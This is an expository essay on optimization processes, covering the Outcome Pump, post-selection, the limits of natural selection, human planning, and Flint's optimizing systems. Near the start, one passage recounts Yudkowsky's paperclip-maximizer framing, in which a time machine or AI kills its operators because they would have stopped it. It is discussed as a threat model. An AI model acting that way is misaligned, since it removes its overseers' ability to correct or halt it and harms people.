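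In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes a machine that pays out money and a pump that resets with probability 99.999999% if the payout is $10 and 99.99999% if it is $100. He writes that such settings tend to give as high an outcome as possible, but they make $100 only ten times more likely relative to $10. If the machine would normally pay $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user will still get $10 about 99% of the time.

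The request in the fire story is graded too, which makes it more dangerous than asking for the mother to be outside. Suppose the explosion throws her 100 metres from the centre, every other way out leaves her 30 metres from it, and the chance of keeping a run doubles with every 10 metres of distance. Under the graded request, the explosion happens 95% of the time and she comes out alive only about one time in 180. If the request is just "out of the building", the explosion happens 44% of the time.

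Breakdowns also limit how closely the pump can imitate a maximizer. The chance of keeping a run can't exceed one. For that chance to keep doubling every 10 metres out to 10 kilometres, where a nuclear explosion might throw her body, it must be at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ at 100 metres. If the nuclear explosion has a chance of one in a trillion and a breakdown one in a billion, the machine will break down 99.9% of the time.

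In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed these devices with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky said he used to tell people to imagine a paperclip maximizer, an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs actually lead to more paperclips. He argued that if killing the operators leads to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, so the machine's output could kill them without the machine feeling any hostility. He also hoped the image would stop people from assuming that a superintelligent AI would miss plans they could see themselves. He thought the AI would be less powerful than the time machine, which could win a lottery with a physically random draw, while the AI would have to rig it.

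The paperclip machine is a maximizer, so it differs from an Outcome Pump with a fixed target. If a pump were set to "at least one more paperclip in this office", someone would usually just buy a box. The argument that danger doesn't require a mind applies to both devices, but whether the operators are likely to die depends on how extreme or improbable the target is.

### What has to be inside the device

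The pump has no desires and makes no predictions. It steers events through gas explosions and fire brigades without a model of either. Whether it searches depends on how we read the reset rule. If failed runs actually happen and the machine then rewinds them, it searches by trial and error. If futures with a reset never happen, as the essay says, there are no failed trials and it doesn't search. The final probabilities are the same on both readings, so hitting the target doesn't require a search.

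The device does contain a representation of its target, because its settings match the mother's photograph and turn her position into a reset probability. The pump is therefore weak evidence that steering can work without one. A better example is the unpublished time-travel story that led Yudkowsky to his general notion of an optimization process and later inspired the pump. The time machine in the story required only that history be consistent. As he told Ngo, the loop killed the people who had built the machine, because they would otherwise have stopped it. Nobody had asked for this outcome, and the machine didn't store a description of it. Natural selection is a real process that also has no stored description of its target.

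### Post-selection and time loops in physics

Computer scientists study a real procedure, post-selection, that has the same mathematics as the Outcome Pump. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, Aaronson defines it as the power to discard every run of a computation in which a given event doesn't occur. For example, to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that make a formula true, one can pick values at random and keep only the runs where the formula comes out true. A real computer still has to carry out the discarded runs. If only one combination works, that takes about a million runs on average for 20 variables and 10³⁰ for 100. The researcher also selects only among events that have already happened, whereas the Outcome Pump determines what happens.

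Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with free post-selection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. One of the hardest of these is to decide whether at least half of all possible combinations make a formula true. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Put all 2ⁿ combinations of the *n* variables into a quantum superposition. Each has an amplitude, a number that can be negative and whose square gives a probability.
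2. Post-select so that a single quantum bit remains, with amplitudes proportional to the number of combinations that make the formula false and the number that make it true. With 10 variables, these might be 513 and 511.
3. Subtract one amplitude from the other. The sign of the result answers the question, but a difference of 2 is too small to detect directly.
4. Post-select again to magnify the difference. The right magnification isn't known in advance, so try 2*n* + 1 powers of two, *n* times each. For 10 variables, that makes 210 repetitions.

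Post-selection also magnifies errors. Aaronson explains that if a post-selected computation relies on the answer of an earlier one, even an exponentially small chance of error in the earlier computation may be too large. This is because the later computation may select an event that is rarer still, in which case most of the surviving runs will contain the error. The Outcome Pump's breakdowns limit its power for the same reason.

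Aaronson also mentions "anthropic computing", which relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. The users arrange not to survive in any branch where the computer fails. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay designed an Outcome Pump along these lines, with a bomb that destroys the surrounding universe whenever the sensors don't register the target. Any survivors would find that the target had occurred. But the failed branches keep their original probability, so anyone forecasting the result before switching on the device would predict that it will almost certainly destroy everything.

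A device closer to Yudkowsky's would need a way into the past. General relativity allows closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that would let a traveller meet her former self. As *The quantum mechanics of time travel through post-selected teleportation* (2010) recounts, Kurt Gödel described a geometry that contains them, and they also appear in the equations for the inside of a rotating black hole. Stephen Hawking suggested that the conditions for creating them can't arise in any physically possible spacetime.

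*Closed timelike curves via post-selection* (Lloyd, Maccone and colleagues, 2010) proposes a rule for such curves that is a quantum form of conditioning. *Perfect state distinguishability and computational speedups with postselected closed timelike curves* (2010) sets out the steps. One starts with a pair of systems in a maximally entangled state, lets one of them interact with an ordinary system, projects the pair back onto the original entangled state, and rescales the result. The projection removes every part of the quantum state that doesn't match the original entangled state, and the rescaling restores the total probability to one, as in ordinary conditioning. If nothing survives the projection, the event can't happen.

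Lloyd and his colleagues simulated the grandfather paradox with single photons. A photon's polarization represented a traveller moving forward in time, and its path represented one moving backward. A plate that rotates polarization served as a "quantum gun", which could "kill" the photon's past self by flipping the photon's state. Two probes recorded the state before and after the gun, and the researchers kept only the runs in which the final measurement matched the initial entangled state. In those runs, the probability that the probes disagreed was 0.01 ± 0.04, which is consistent with the photon never killing its past self.

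The more accurate the gun was, the fewer runs survived. In theory, a gun that works 99% of the time leaves a hundredth as many runs as one that never works, and the gun misfired in every run that survives. The researchers produced the effect by discarding runs, not by sending a photon back in time. Lloyd and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed a closed timelike curve or any sign of the effect in nature.

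Their rule also preserves the relative odds of the outcomes it allows. In another paradox, a time traveller shows a mathematician a proof that she learned from the mathematician's own book, so nobody ever worked it out. Under the rule, this loop produces an unbiased mixture of all possible proofs, valid and invalid. It would reliably produce a valid proof only if something in the loop rejected the invalid ones.

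A real time loop might instead follow an older rule from the physicist David Deutsch, which requires the state that enters the loop to equal the state that comes out. This condition can always be met. In the grandfather paradox, the traveller's state is an even mixture of alive and dead. The gun always works, and the loop swaps alive and dead, so the mixture comes out unchanged. Deutsch's loop reaches consistency without discarding any runs, so a time machine that followed his rule would not make the user's coin land heads by resetting whenever it landed tails.

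## How natural selection and human planning reach narrow targets

The Outcome Pump uses a time machine to discard every future that misses its target and start again from the beginning. Natural selection can't reset time, but it doesn't have to start again, because each generation begins with whatever survived the last one. Creationists who compare evolution to shaking a box of atoms overlook this accumulation.

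Suppose an organism has 100 genes, each of which can be in a good or a bad version. Someone who set all the genes at random would need about 10³⁰ tries to get 100 good ones. Now suppose she starts with an organism that has 50 good genes, copies it, switches one randomly chosen gene in the copy, and keeps the copy only if it is better. At first half of all switches are improvements, and at the end only one in a hundred is. The expected number of copies is

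100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450

Both methods produce the same organism, which scores 100 bits if all combinations are equally likely under the baseline. The second is faster because it only has to find one improvement at a time. It also works without anyone knowing which versions are good, as long as better organisms leave more descendants, which inherit their genes.

The example assumes that each good gene helps by itself. If an organism gained nothing until all 100 were good, selection would have no improvements to keep along the way and would do no better than shaking the box. The reply to the creationist therefore depends on there being a series of useful steps that leads to organs such as the eye. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger tested this for the eye's shape in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). They started with a flat patch of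 light-sensitive tissue and changed its dimensions by 1% at a time, so that each change let the eye pick out finer detail. After 1,829 steps, they reached an eye with a lens like a fish's. Assuming deliberately weak selection, they estimated that this would take fewer than 364,000 generations.

A structure can also begin with a different job. In a comment under his essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that is accidentally copied twice. One copy can keep making the original protein while the other mutates, and the organism may end up with two complex proteins that do different things, without the second having to arise from a random string.

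Natural selection is not guaranteed to find the best design. It can get stuck at a design where every small change is harmful, even if a large change would help. Genes can also interact in such complicated ways that a population would take impractically long to reach even the nearest design of this kind.

### What a substitution is worth

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes the geneticist Motoo Kimura as one of the first to treat selection as a way of acquiring information about the environment. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would occur by chance. He found that a population gains this information at a rate proportional to its "substitutional load", the fitness it loses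 while a better version of a gene is replacing a worse one.

In a simple model, one in 1,000 members of a large population has the better version of a gene. Without selection, the chance that this version eventually takes over equals its share of the population, one in 1,000. If selection makes the takeover certain, it has contributed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

While the takeover is under way, the average member reproduces more slowly than the best. If the better version has an advantage *s* and a share *p*, this shortfall is *s*(1 − *p*), and *p* grows at a rate of *s p*(1 − *p*). The total shortfall over the whole takeover, starting from a share of *p*₀, is

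∫ *s*(1 − *p*) d*t* = ∫ d*p*/*p* = ln(1/*p*₀)

The total load is 6.9 whatever the size of the advantage, because a larger advantage causes a larger shortfall for a proportionally shorter time. This total is a natural logarithm, and the information gained is the same logarithm in base two, so each unit of load gives 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.

Kimura used a load of 0.199 per generation from his earlier work, which comes to 0.29 bits. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

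The load is limited because organisms have only so many offspring to lose. This problem is known as Haldane's dilemma, after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2024), in *Substitution load revisited*, argue that biologists have confused several versions of it. Their version starts from the number of surplus offspring and the proportion of deaths that are "selective", meaning that they help to change which genes are common. A landslide that kills rabbits regardless of their genes uses up offspring without contributing to that change. Matheson and colleagues conclude that a high proportion of deaths can be selective, so the limit may be less strict than Haldane feared.

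### One bit a generation?

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gives a simpler argument for a speed limit. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has picked one in eight, which is 3 bits. He put the figure for mammals at about 1 bit per generation, equivalent to half the children dying. This bit is the total for the whole gene pool, not for each animal, and is split among all the genes under selection.

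Yudkowsky then tried to calculate how much information selection can preserve against copying errors. In a stable population, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they appear. He assumed that removing each one takes one death, however mild its effect, since a milder mutation spreads to more animals before it kills one. He concluded that with one error per 10⁸ DNA bases per generation and 1 bit of selection, a mammal could maintain at most 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base. The human genome has about 3 billion bases.

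Yudkowsky also wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't give the result he expected, and he added a notice to the essay saying so. According to a summary on LessWrong, he probably overlooked that one death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation causes one death. Suppose the average animal has 10,000 harmful mutations, inherited independently. The standard deviation is then about 100, and the better half of the population has about 80 fewer mutations than average, so killing the worse half removes about 80 mutations per animal. Under these assumptions, the amount of information that selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate, not the inverse. At one error per 10⁸ bases, the limit would be around 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times the length of the human genome.

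The physicist David MacKay had used the same reasoning to argue that sex speeds up evolution, in a chapter called *Why have sex?* in his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model, an organism's fitness is its number of good genes. Each generation has twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but on the order of the square root of the number of genes with it.

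With 10,000 genes, half of them good, the number of good genes has a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half have about 40 more good genes than average. When they mate at random, their children have the same average as they do, and recombination (the mixing of the parents' genes) restores most of the spread, so selection can repeat this gain in the next generation. Without recombination, the survivors' descendants are copies that differ only by new mutations, and the spread soon runs out.

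Whether these 40 genes are worth 40 bits depends on how one counts. Increasing the share of good genes from 50% to 50.4% moves the population less than half a bit away from random genomes. The same selection applied at 90% adds only about 24 good genes, but these are worth 76 bits because random genomes with that many good genes are much rarer. By either count, selection can soon far exceed one bit per generation.

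MacKay's assumptions are generous. In his model, every gene adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the other genes, and selection removes exactly the less fit half of the population. In real organisms, a gene may help only in combination with others, which recombination can break up, and many deaths are accidents. So although the model shows that the limit of one bit per generation isn't a law of information theory, we can't conclude from it that rabbits gain dozens of bits per generation.

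The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose most of a program's bits are generated at random or determined by earlier bits, and the programmer can set a bit only K times. In one sense the program contains only K meaningful bits, but someone who examined it might find that nearly all its bits do something. Yudkowsky replied that the limit on speed is indeed not a limit on how many DNA bases change, but he still thought that selection has to protect each working base from copying errors.

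### A limit proportional to population size

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) derive a more general limit. They compare a population evolving under selection with the same population evolving without it, keeping mutation and genetic drift the same. If ψ is the distribution of outcomes with selection and φ is the distribution without it, the information due to selection is the relative entropy D(ψ‖φ).

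The outcome can be the mix of genotypes in the population, the genotype of a randomly chosen member, or a visible trait. The information never increases from the first to the second or from the second to the third, so a limit on the first also applies to the other two in the long run.

They prove that the gain in one generation is at most *k* × *N* × C. Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 if selection acts on both parents. C is the average cost of selection, which for any given population is

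C = Σ *x*(*g*) *w*(*g*) log₂ *w*(*g*)

where *x*(*g*) is the share of genotype *g* and *w*(*g*) its fitness relative to the average. If half the population can't reproduce and the other half reproduces twice as much as average, C is exactly 1. The older argument would then allow one bit per generation, while the new limit allows at least *N*.

Selection comes close to this limit only when it is weak. Suppose a beneficial mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. To guarantee that the mutation takes over, selection would have to let only this member reproduce. This would contribute log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, which is one bit per unit of cost. With an advantage of 3%, the mutation has about a 6% chance of taking over, compared with 1% by luck alone. This contributes only 0.08 bits, but the cost is also much lower, and as selection gets still weaker, the yield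 approaches 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is inefficient because much of the cost goes into making the mutation spread faster than it would by luck, which doesn't change the final result.

Weak selection is also the most efficient way to preserve information. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, where each good gene increased fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits with a cost of selection of 0.0012 per generation. It controlled each gene only loosely, since 0.088 bits per gene means that each was good about 67% of the time. But an organism with 670 good genes out of 1,000 is almost 11 standard deviations above the average expected by chance.

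| Model | Main assumptions | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | Load of 0.199 | 0.29 |
| Yudkowsky's argument for mammals | Half the offspring die | At most 1 |
| MacKay's model without sex | Fitter half survive, genes add up | About 1 |
| MacKay's model with sex | The same, with 10,000 genes | Up to about 40 more good genes |
| Limit from Hledík and colleagues | Population of 10,000, two parents, cost of 0.03 | At most 600 |

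At 600 bits per generation, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

All these limits depend on variation, since selection cannot change a population of identical organisms. *Limits on the Evolutionary Rates of Biological Traits* (García-Pintos, 2022) derives inequalities that link the speed of evolution to the amount of variation, including when mutation or chance drives the change. In *information geometry 16*, the mathematician John Baez proves a simple version, in which the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness. If half a population grows by 10% a year and the other half not at all, the variance is 0.0025 and the rate of learning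 is 0.05 per year. Both are zero once the faster half has taken over.

### Does selection have an ordering?

In nature, which of two gene variants does better can depend on which others are present, though we have assumed so far that good genes stay good. This matters because a process has optimization power only relative to an ordering of outcomes. The rankings can even form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Yudkowsky doesn't count moving around such a cycle as optimization.

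Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996) found such a cycle in the side-blotched lizards of California. Males with orange throats are aggressive and take territory from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak into the large territories of orange-throated males to mate. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males away. So each type does well when the type it beats is common. Over about six years, the most common colour went from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue.

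Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2002) set up a similar contest among three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One produces a poison, the second is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant. The poisonous strain kills the sensitive one, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrows the poisonous one because making poison slows growth even more. On an undisturbed plate, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours, all three strains survived in shifting patches. In a shaken flask, the sensitive strain died out first and then the poisonous one, leaving only the resistant strain. Sensitive bacteria added at that point would outgrow the resistant strain, so its survival in the flask doesn't show that resistance ranks highest.

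A cycle of choices can be consistent. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a good book every few hours. His choice varies because his needs change. Similarly, one can rank throat colours separately for each mix of rivals. But the ranking then depends on the state of the population, which selection itself keeps changing.

Natural selection can even lower a population's average reproduction. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees leaves 10 seedlings. A tall mutant gets more light and leaves 12. When all the trees are tall, they shade each other and spend energy on their trunks, so each leaves 7, while a short tree among them would leave only 3. Tall trees leave more seedlings than short ones at every stage, but the average falls from 10 to 7.

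### The dispute over maximizing fitness

In 1930, the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher appeared to have proved that selection always increases fitness. His "fundamental theorem" states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, which can't be negative. The trees show that this can't be true of the total change in average fitness. In 1972, the population geneticist George Price offered an interpretation that makes the theorem correct, in which it describes only the change that selection causes directly by altering gene frequencies. It leaves out changes in the genes' environment, including competition from other members of the population. In the forest, the direct effect of selection is always positive because tall trees do better than short ones, but the growing shade outweighs it.

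Even when fitnesses are fixed, selection may be unable to give everyone the best genotype. For example, one copy of the sickle gene gives some protection from malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, a serious illness. Suppose relative fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. The gene settles at a frequency of one in nine. Average fitness is then 0.91, the highest possible under random mating, but only 20% of people have the fittest genotype. If fitness depends on several interacting genes, average fitness can fall because recombination breaks up good combinations, as the statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964.

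The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen defends a different kind of maximization. His "Formal Darwinism" project connects the equations for gene frequencies with a problem in which each organism chooses the best available strategy. Roughly, he proves that if every organism has the best strategy, selection has no tendency to change gene frequencies and no available mutant could spread, and that the reverse also holds. The result would justify biologists in asking what an animal is "trying" to achieve.

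In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016) concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a biologically significant principle of maximization. In the sickle-cell case, for instance, gene frequencies have stopped changing but most people lack the best genotype. Grafen's results allow for this, because a mutation that gave everyone the protection without the illness could still spread. But the results don't guarantee that such a mutation will appear or that the population will ever reach the optimum. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

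In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. He thinks the first can be legitimate if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to a single goal. He is more sceptical of the second. The lizards illustrate why, since each lizard may behave sensibly while the population keeps cycling through the same states.

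Birch's advice seems right for optimization too. The eye in Nilsson and Pelger's model improves by a standard that stays the same for thousands of generations, so selection has a clear ordering to follow. Selection has no such ordering for the throat colours, but the same lizards have lungs, eyes and legs that work whatever colour is common, so selection can steer some features while others cycle.

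### A proposed law of increasing functional information

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and seven colleagues proposed a much broader principle in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). Under their law, a system's functional information, which was about 37 bits for ATP-binding proteins, will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this to stars and minerals as well as to life. Earth, for example, started with a few dozen kinds of minerals and now has about 6,000. They count lasting a long time as a function, so a mineral that survives when others dissolve has undergone selection.

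The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch (2025) criticizes such proposals in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*. He argues that their supporters ignore decades of evolutionary theory and fail to distinguish mutation from selection. He sees no evidence that selection constantly favors greater complexity, and plenty of evidence against it.

Parasites are a difficulty for the law, since tapeworms have lost their gut. Its defenders can reply that functional information isn't complexity. A simpler tapeworm may be better at living in an intestine, and few other configurations may do it equally well. But this reply again depends on how we choose the function. If we choose it after seeing what survived, the law is close to true by definition, because whatever survived was good at surviving. If we name it in advance, as a laboratory does when it selects proteins that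 bind ATP, the claim is testable but no longer universal. The lizards are again a counterexample if the function is to beat a fixed set of rivals, since orange-throated lizards do this well one year and badly a few years later.

### Trying things out in a model

Selection has to test every variation on real organisms. In the example of 100 genes, reaching the target took about 450 copies, of which about 400 were failures. A person designing a bridge can reject 400 designs on paper before building one. According to the LessWrong wiki page *Optimization*, an agent does this by modeling the process it wants to influence, predicting the outcomes of different actions, and choosing an action based on how it ranks those outcomes.

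Trials in a model take much less time and effort than real ones, but there are still too many possible plans to try them all. A plan with 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,576 versions. People narrow the search by thinking in general terms. A traveller who knows that no road crosses the sea can reject every plan that involves driving to Iceland without considering each route. She can also split a problem into parts. If the 20 decisions fall into four groups of five that don't affect each other, she needs to compare only 4 × 32, or 128, options. Yudkowsky thinks this ability to abstract is why a graduate student can do in an hour what natural selection could not do in a billion years, a comparison he credits to the biologist Cynthia Kenyon. Sexual populations get part of the same benefit, since recombination brings together good genes that arose in different animals, but natural selection can't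 reject a whole class of organisms before any of them has lived.

Planning can also pass through stages that are useless or harmful by themselves. A chess player may give up her queen to win five moves later. Natural selection can't favour a mutation for being useful a thousand generations later. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky cites the freely rotating wheel, which had evolved only three times as far as biologists knew. Half a wheel doesn't help an animal move, but an engineer can work on a wheel for months before it turns.

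A planner with a wrong model can choose a plan that works in the model but fails in reality. Natural selection avoids this error because it uses no model, but it can only adapt organisms to past conditions. Many night-flying insects circle street lamps because whatever reflex makes them do so didn't reduce their ancestors' survival or reproduction. Engineers build prototypes partly to combine the two methods. They do most of their searching in a model, then test the resulting designs physically to find those that fail despite working in the model.

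A mind can also take in information much faster than a genome. Someone who memorizes a ten-digit phone number gains 33 bits in about a minute, while a population would need over 100 generations to gain as much at Kimura's rate. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that evolved learning and inference can overcome a fundamental limit on how fast information passes from the environment to the genome. He argues that they still face a similar limit, because organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them.

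### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the term "optimization process" covers two different things. A selection process can produce many candidates, get feedback on each, and keep the best. His main example is simulated annealing, a computer algorithm that tries one solution after another and sometimes accepts a worse one early on to avoid getting stuck. Only the final solution matters. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its fins, but it can't try several routes and then choose the best one.

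The difference between selection and control affects how we measure optimization. In a selection process, the possibilities are candidates that the process could actually produce and test, so we can often sample them to see how rare good ones are. In a control process, all but one of the possibilities are hypothetical. To say that the missile hit a small target, we need to judge where it would have gone with its fins locked or moving at random, so we again have to choose a default.

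| Process | What it can try | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Many solutions, one after another | The program overwrites them |
| Heat-seeking missile | One flight | A miss is final |
| Thermostat | One history of temperatures | The room is cold for a while |
| Natural selection in a population | Many organisms at once | They leave few or no descendants |
| A person planning a journey | Many imagined journeys, one real one | She forgets the imagined ones |

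The traveller in the last row is a hard case because she both selects and controls. She selects among possible journeys in her head, then controls the single journey she takes, and if a train is cancelled she has to continue from where she is. Each kind of process can contain the other. A missile might run a search on its computer before each turn, and an engineer might select among thousands of simulated missiles, each of which is a controller.

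Natural selection is a hard case for a different reason. Within a population, it fits Demski's description of selection well, since thousands of rabbits undergo a test at the same time. But the tests also change the conditions later generations face, as when tall trees shade the forest, and if a species dies out, nobody restores an earlier version. Viewed as the whole history of life on Earth, evolution ran only once, like the missile.

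A thermostat controls a room's temperature without comparing alternatives, because its designers already found a rule that works. It can therefore be very effective in the conditions they planned for and useless in others. A controller that searches a model at each step can find a response its designers never considered, but searching takes time and computation. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how often conditions change and how good the model is.

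### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts win by searching further ahead. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess player, studied players thinking aloud in the 1940s and found that grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than weaker experts. The grandmasters seemed to notice better moves from the start. But chess is so complicated that it is hard to estimate how far ahead a player planned from her moves, and many laboratory puzzles are so simple that nobody needs to plan far.

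Bas van Opheusden and colleagues chose a game in between for *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. There are 36 possible first moves, about 1.4 million sequences of four moves, and 1.4 billion sequences of six. Nobody could check them all, so the researchers modelled a player who does the following:

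1. Score a position by simple features, such as how many pieces each side has in a line. Sometimes overlook a feature.
2. Follow up the most promising move, imagine the opponent's best reply, and score the resulting position.
3. Drop moves that look much worse than the best one.
4. Repeat until it is time to stop, then play the move that looks best.

They fitted this model to each person's choices and calculated how many moves ahead the fitted model searched. They also checked the model against data they hadn't used to fit it, including how long people took to move and where they looked on the board. Stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. They also remembered and reconstructed the features of positions more accurately.

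De Groot may still be right about chess, where recognizing patterns may matter more. The researchers also inferred planning depth from a fitted model rather than observing it directly. If real players think differently, for example by planning backwards from a winning pattern, the model could record this as a deeper forward search. The predictions about time and eye movements make this less likely but don't rule it out. In either case, the players came nowhere near checking all the sequences. They improved partly by searching further and partly by seeing more of what was on the board, so their search and their model of the board improved together.

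### When the planner's preferences are inconsistent

A planner needs a ranking of outcomes to choose a plan, but people's rankings can be inconsistent. Commenting on *Optimization*, a reader suggested that people often return to where they started, just as genes do. Someone may want security, get it, become bored, look for adventure and then long for security again. Other readers replied that this might be like a prisoner who wants a book after a meal, which involves no inconsistency. One proposed a stricter test, that a person may have circular preferences if completing the cycle leaves her worse off than staying where she was.

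In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether people's preferences really form cycles. He offered eight participants pairs of gambles from a list of five. The first gave 7 chances in 24 of winning $5, and each of the others gave one more chance in 24 but 25 cents less, down to 11 chances of winning $4. When two gambles were adjacent on the list, many of the participants ignored the small difference in probability and chose the larger prize. Between the first and the last, they chose the better chance of winning. So they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first. Tversky had chosen the eight from a group of 18 because they seemed likely to behave this way. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later argued that most such data could also come from people whose preferences are consistent at any given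 moment but change from one choice to the next.

A group can also have circular preferences, even when none of its members does. Suppose three friends are choosing between the beach, the mountains and the city. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers the mountains, then the city, then the beach, and the third prefers the city, then the beach, then the mountains. Two of the three prefer the beach to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the beach. A committee that plans by majority vote may therefore have no consistent ordering of outcomes to optimize.

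"Optimization process" is therefore an approximate description of both people and natural selection, but the error may be small. Someone whose preferences among Tversky's five gambles form a cycle would still choose any of them over losing her house. Ranking all five as tied makes her ordering consistent again. If they are equally likely under the baseline, this lowers the score for reaching any one of them by at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Treating the three throat colours as tied lowers a lizard's score by at most 1.6 bits, which is tiny compared with the millions of bits that separate the animal from a random arrangement of its atoms.

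## Optimization as convergence despite disturbance

People can disagree about whether a random arrangement of its atoms is the right baseline for scoring a lizard. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint avoids asking what would have happened otherwise by looking at how a system behaves from many different starting points. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way.

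The system includes whatever does the work as well as whatever changes. One of Flint's examples is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, a power supply, materials and a blueprint. If we leave the chamber alone, the builders turn the materials into a house. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. But if someone scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no builders remain, there will be no house. Every basin of attraction is limited, and Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when it leaves its basin.

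Yudkowsky compares a result with what would have happened without the process, whereas Flint compares different runs of the same system with nothing removed. Each approach can count a case as optimization when the other doesn't. The lottery winner who scored 23.3 bits isn't part of an optimizing system under Flint's definition, because she would probably have lost if anything had jostled the balls. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a steep valley scores zero on Yudkowsky's measure if the baseline is a forecast of what balls in valleys do, but Flint counts the ball and the valley as an optimizing system because the ball reaches the bottom from every side.

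Flint still needs a way to compare sizes, since the target has to be small relative to the basin. If a valley has 1,024 equally weighted positions and the target is the lowest one, the target is 1/1,024 of the basin, which we could report as 10 bits. But a different list of positions would give a different fraction, as it did with the light switches. His definition removes the need for a default course of events, but we still have to decide how much weight to give each state.

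### The square-root program

Flint's first detailed example is a short program that finds the square root of two by making (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible:

1. Start with an estimate *x*, such as 1.
2. Calculate the slope of the objective at *x*, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2).
3. Subtract 0.001 times the slope from *x*.
4. Repeat until the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size.

Starting from 1, this takes about 1,300 steps. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards the root. Most programs, by contrast, crash or give a wrong answer if someone changes an important variable halfway through.

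Flint writes that the starting estimate can be any number whatsoever, but this isn't true of his program. Each step replaces *x* with

*x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²)

The expression in brackets is positive as long as *x* is below √252, or about 15.87. From any positive start below that, the estimate stays positive and settles at √2. Larger starts can lead elsewhere:

| Starting estimate | Where the program ends |
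|---|---|
| 0 | At 0, because the slope there is zero |
| Between 0 and 15.87 | √2 |
| Between 15.87 and 21.00 | −√2 |
| Between 21.00 and 22.41 | √2 or −√2, in alternating and ever narrower bands |
| Above 22.41 | Nowhere, because the estimates grow without limit |

Negative starts give the mirror image, so every start between −15.87 and 0 leads to −√2. At 22.41 the expression in brackets is −1, so each step only flips the sign of the estimate. From any start above 22.41, every step overshoots by more than the last. A start at 23 leads to −25.5, then 40.5, then −225, and the numbers soon become too large for the computer.

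The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin is smaller than Flint claimed. Overwriting the estimate with 100 would stop the program from converging. Its designer could make the program more robust by taking smaller steps, but it would run more slowly. With steps a tenth as large, the estimates diverge only if they start beyond about 70.7 in size, and the program takes about ten times as long.

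A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance is just at another starting point, from which it reaches the target by definition. This is right for a single disturbance but not for repeated ones. If someone resets the estimate to 1 every 100 steps, it climbs to about 1.29 each time and never reaches the root, even though it stays in the basin. A system can fail because it recovers too slowly, and a map of its basin doesn't show how fast it recovers.

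### Robustness, duality and retargetability

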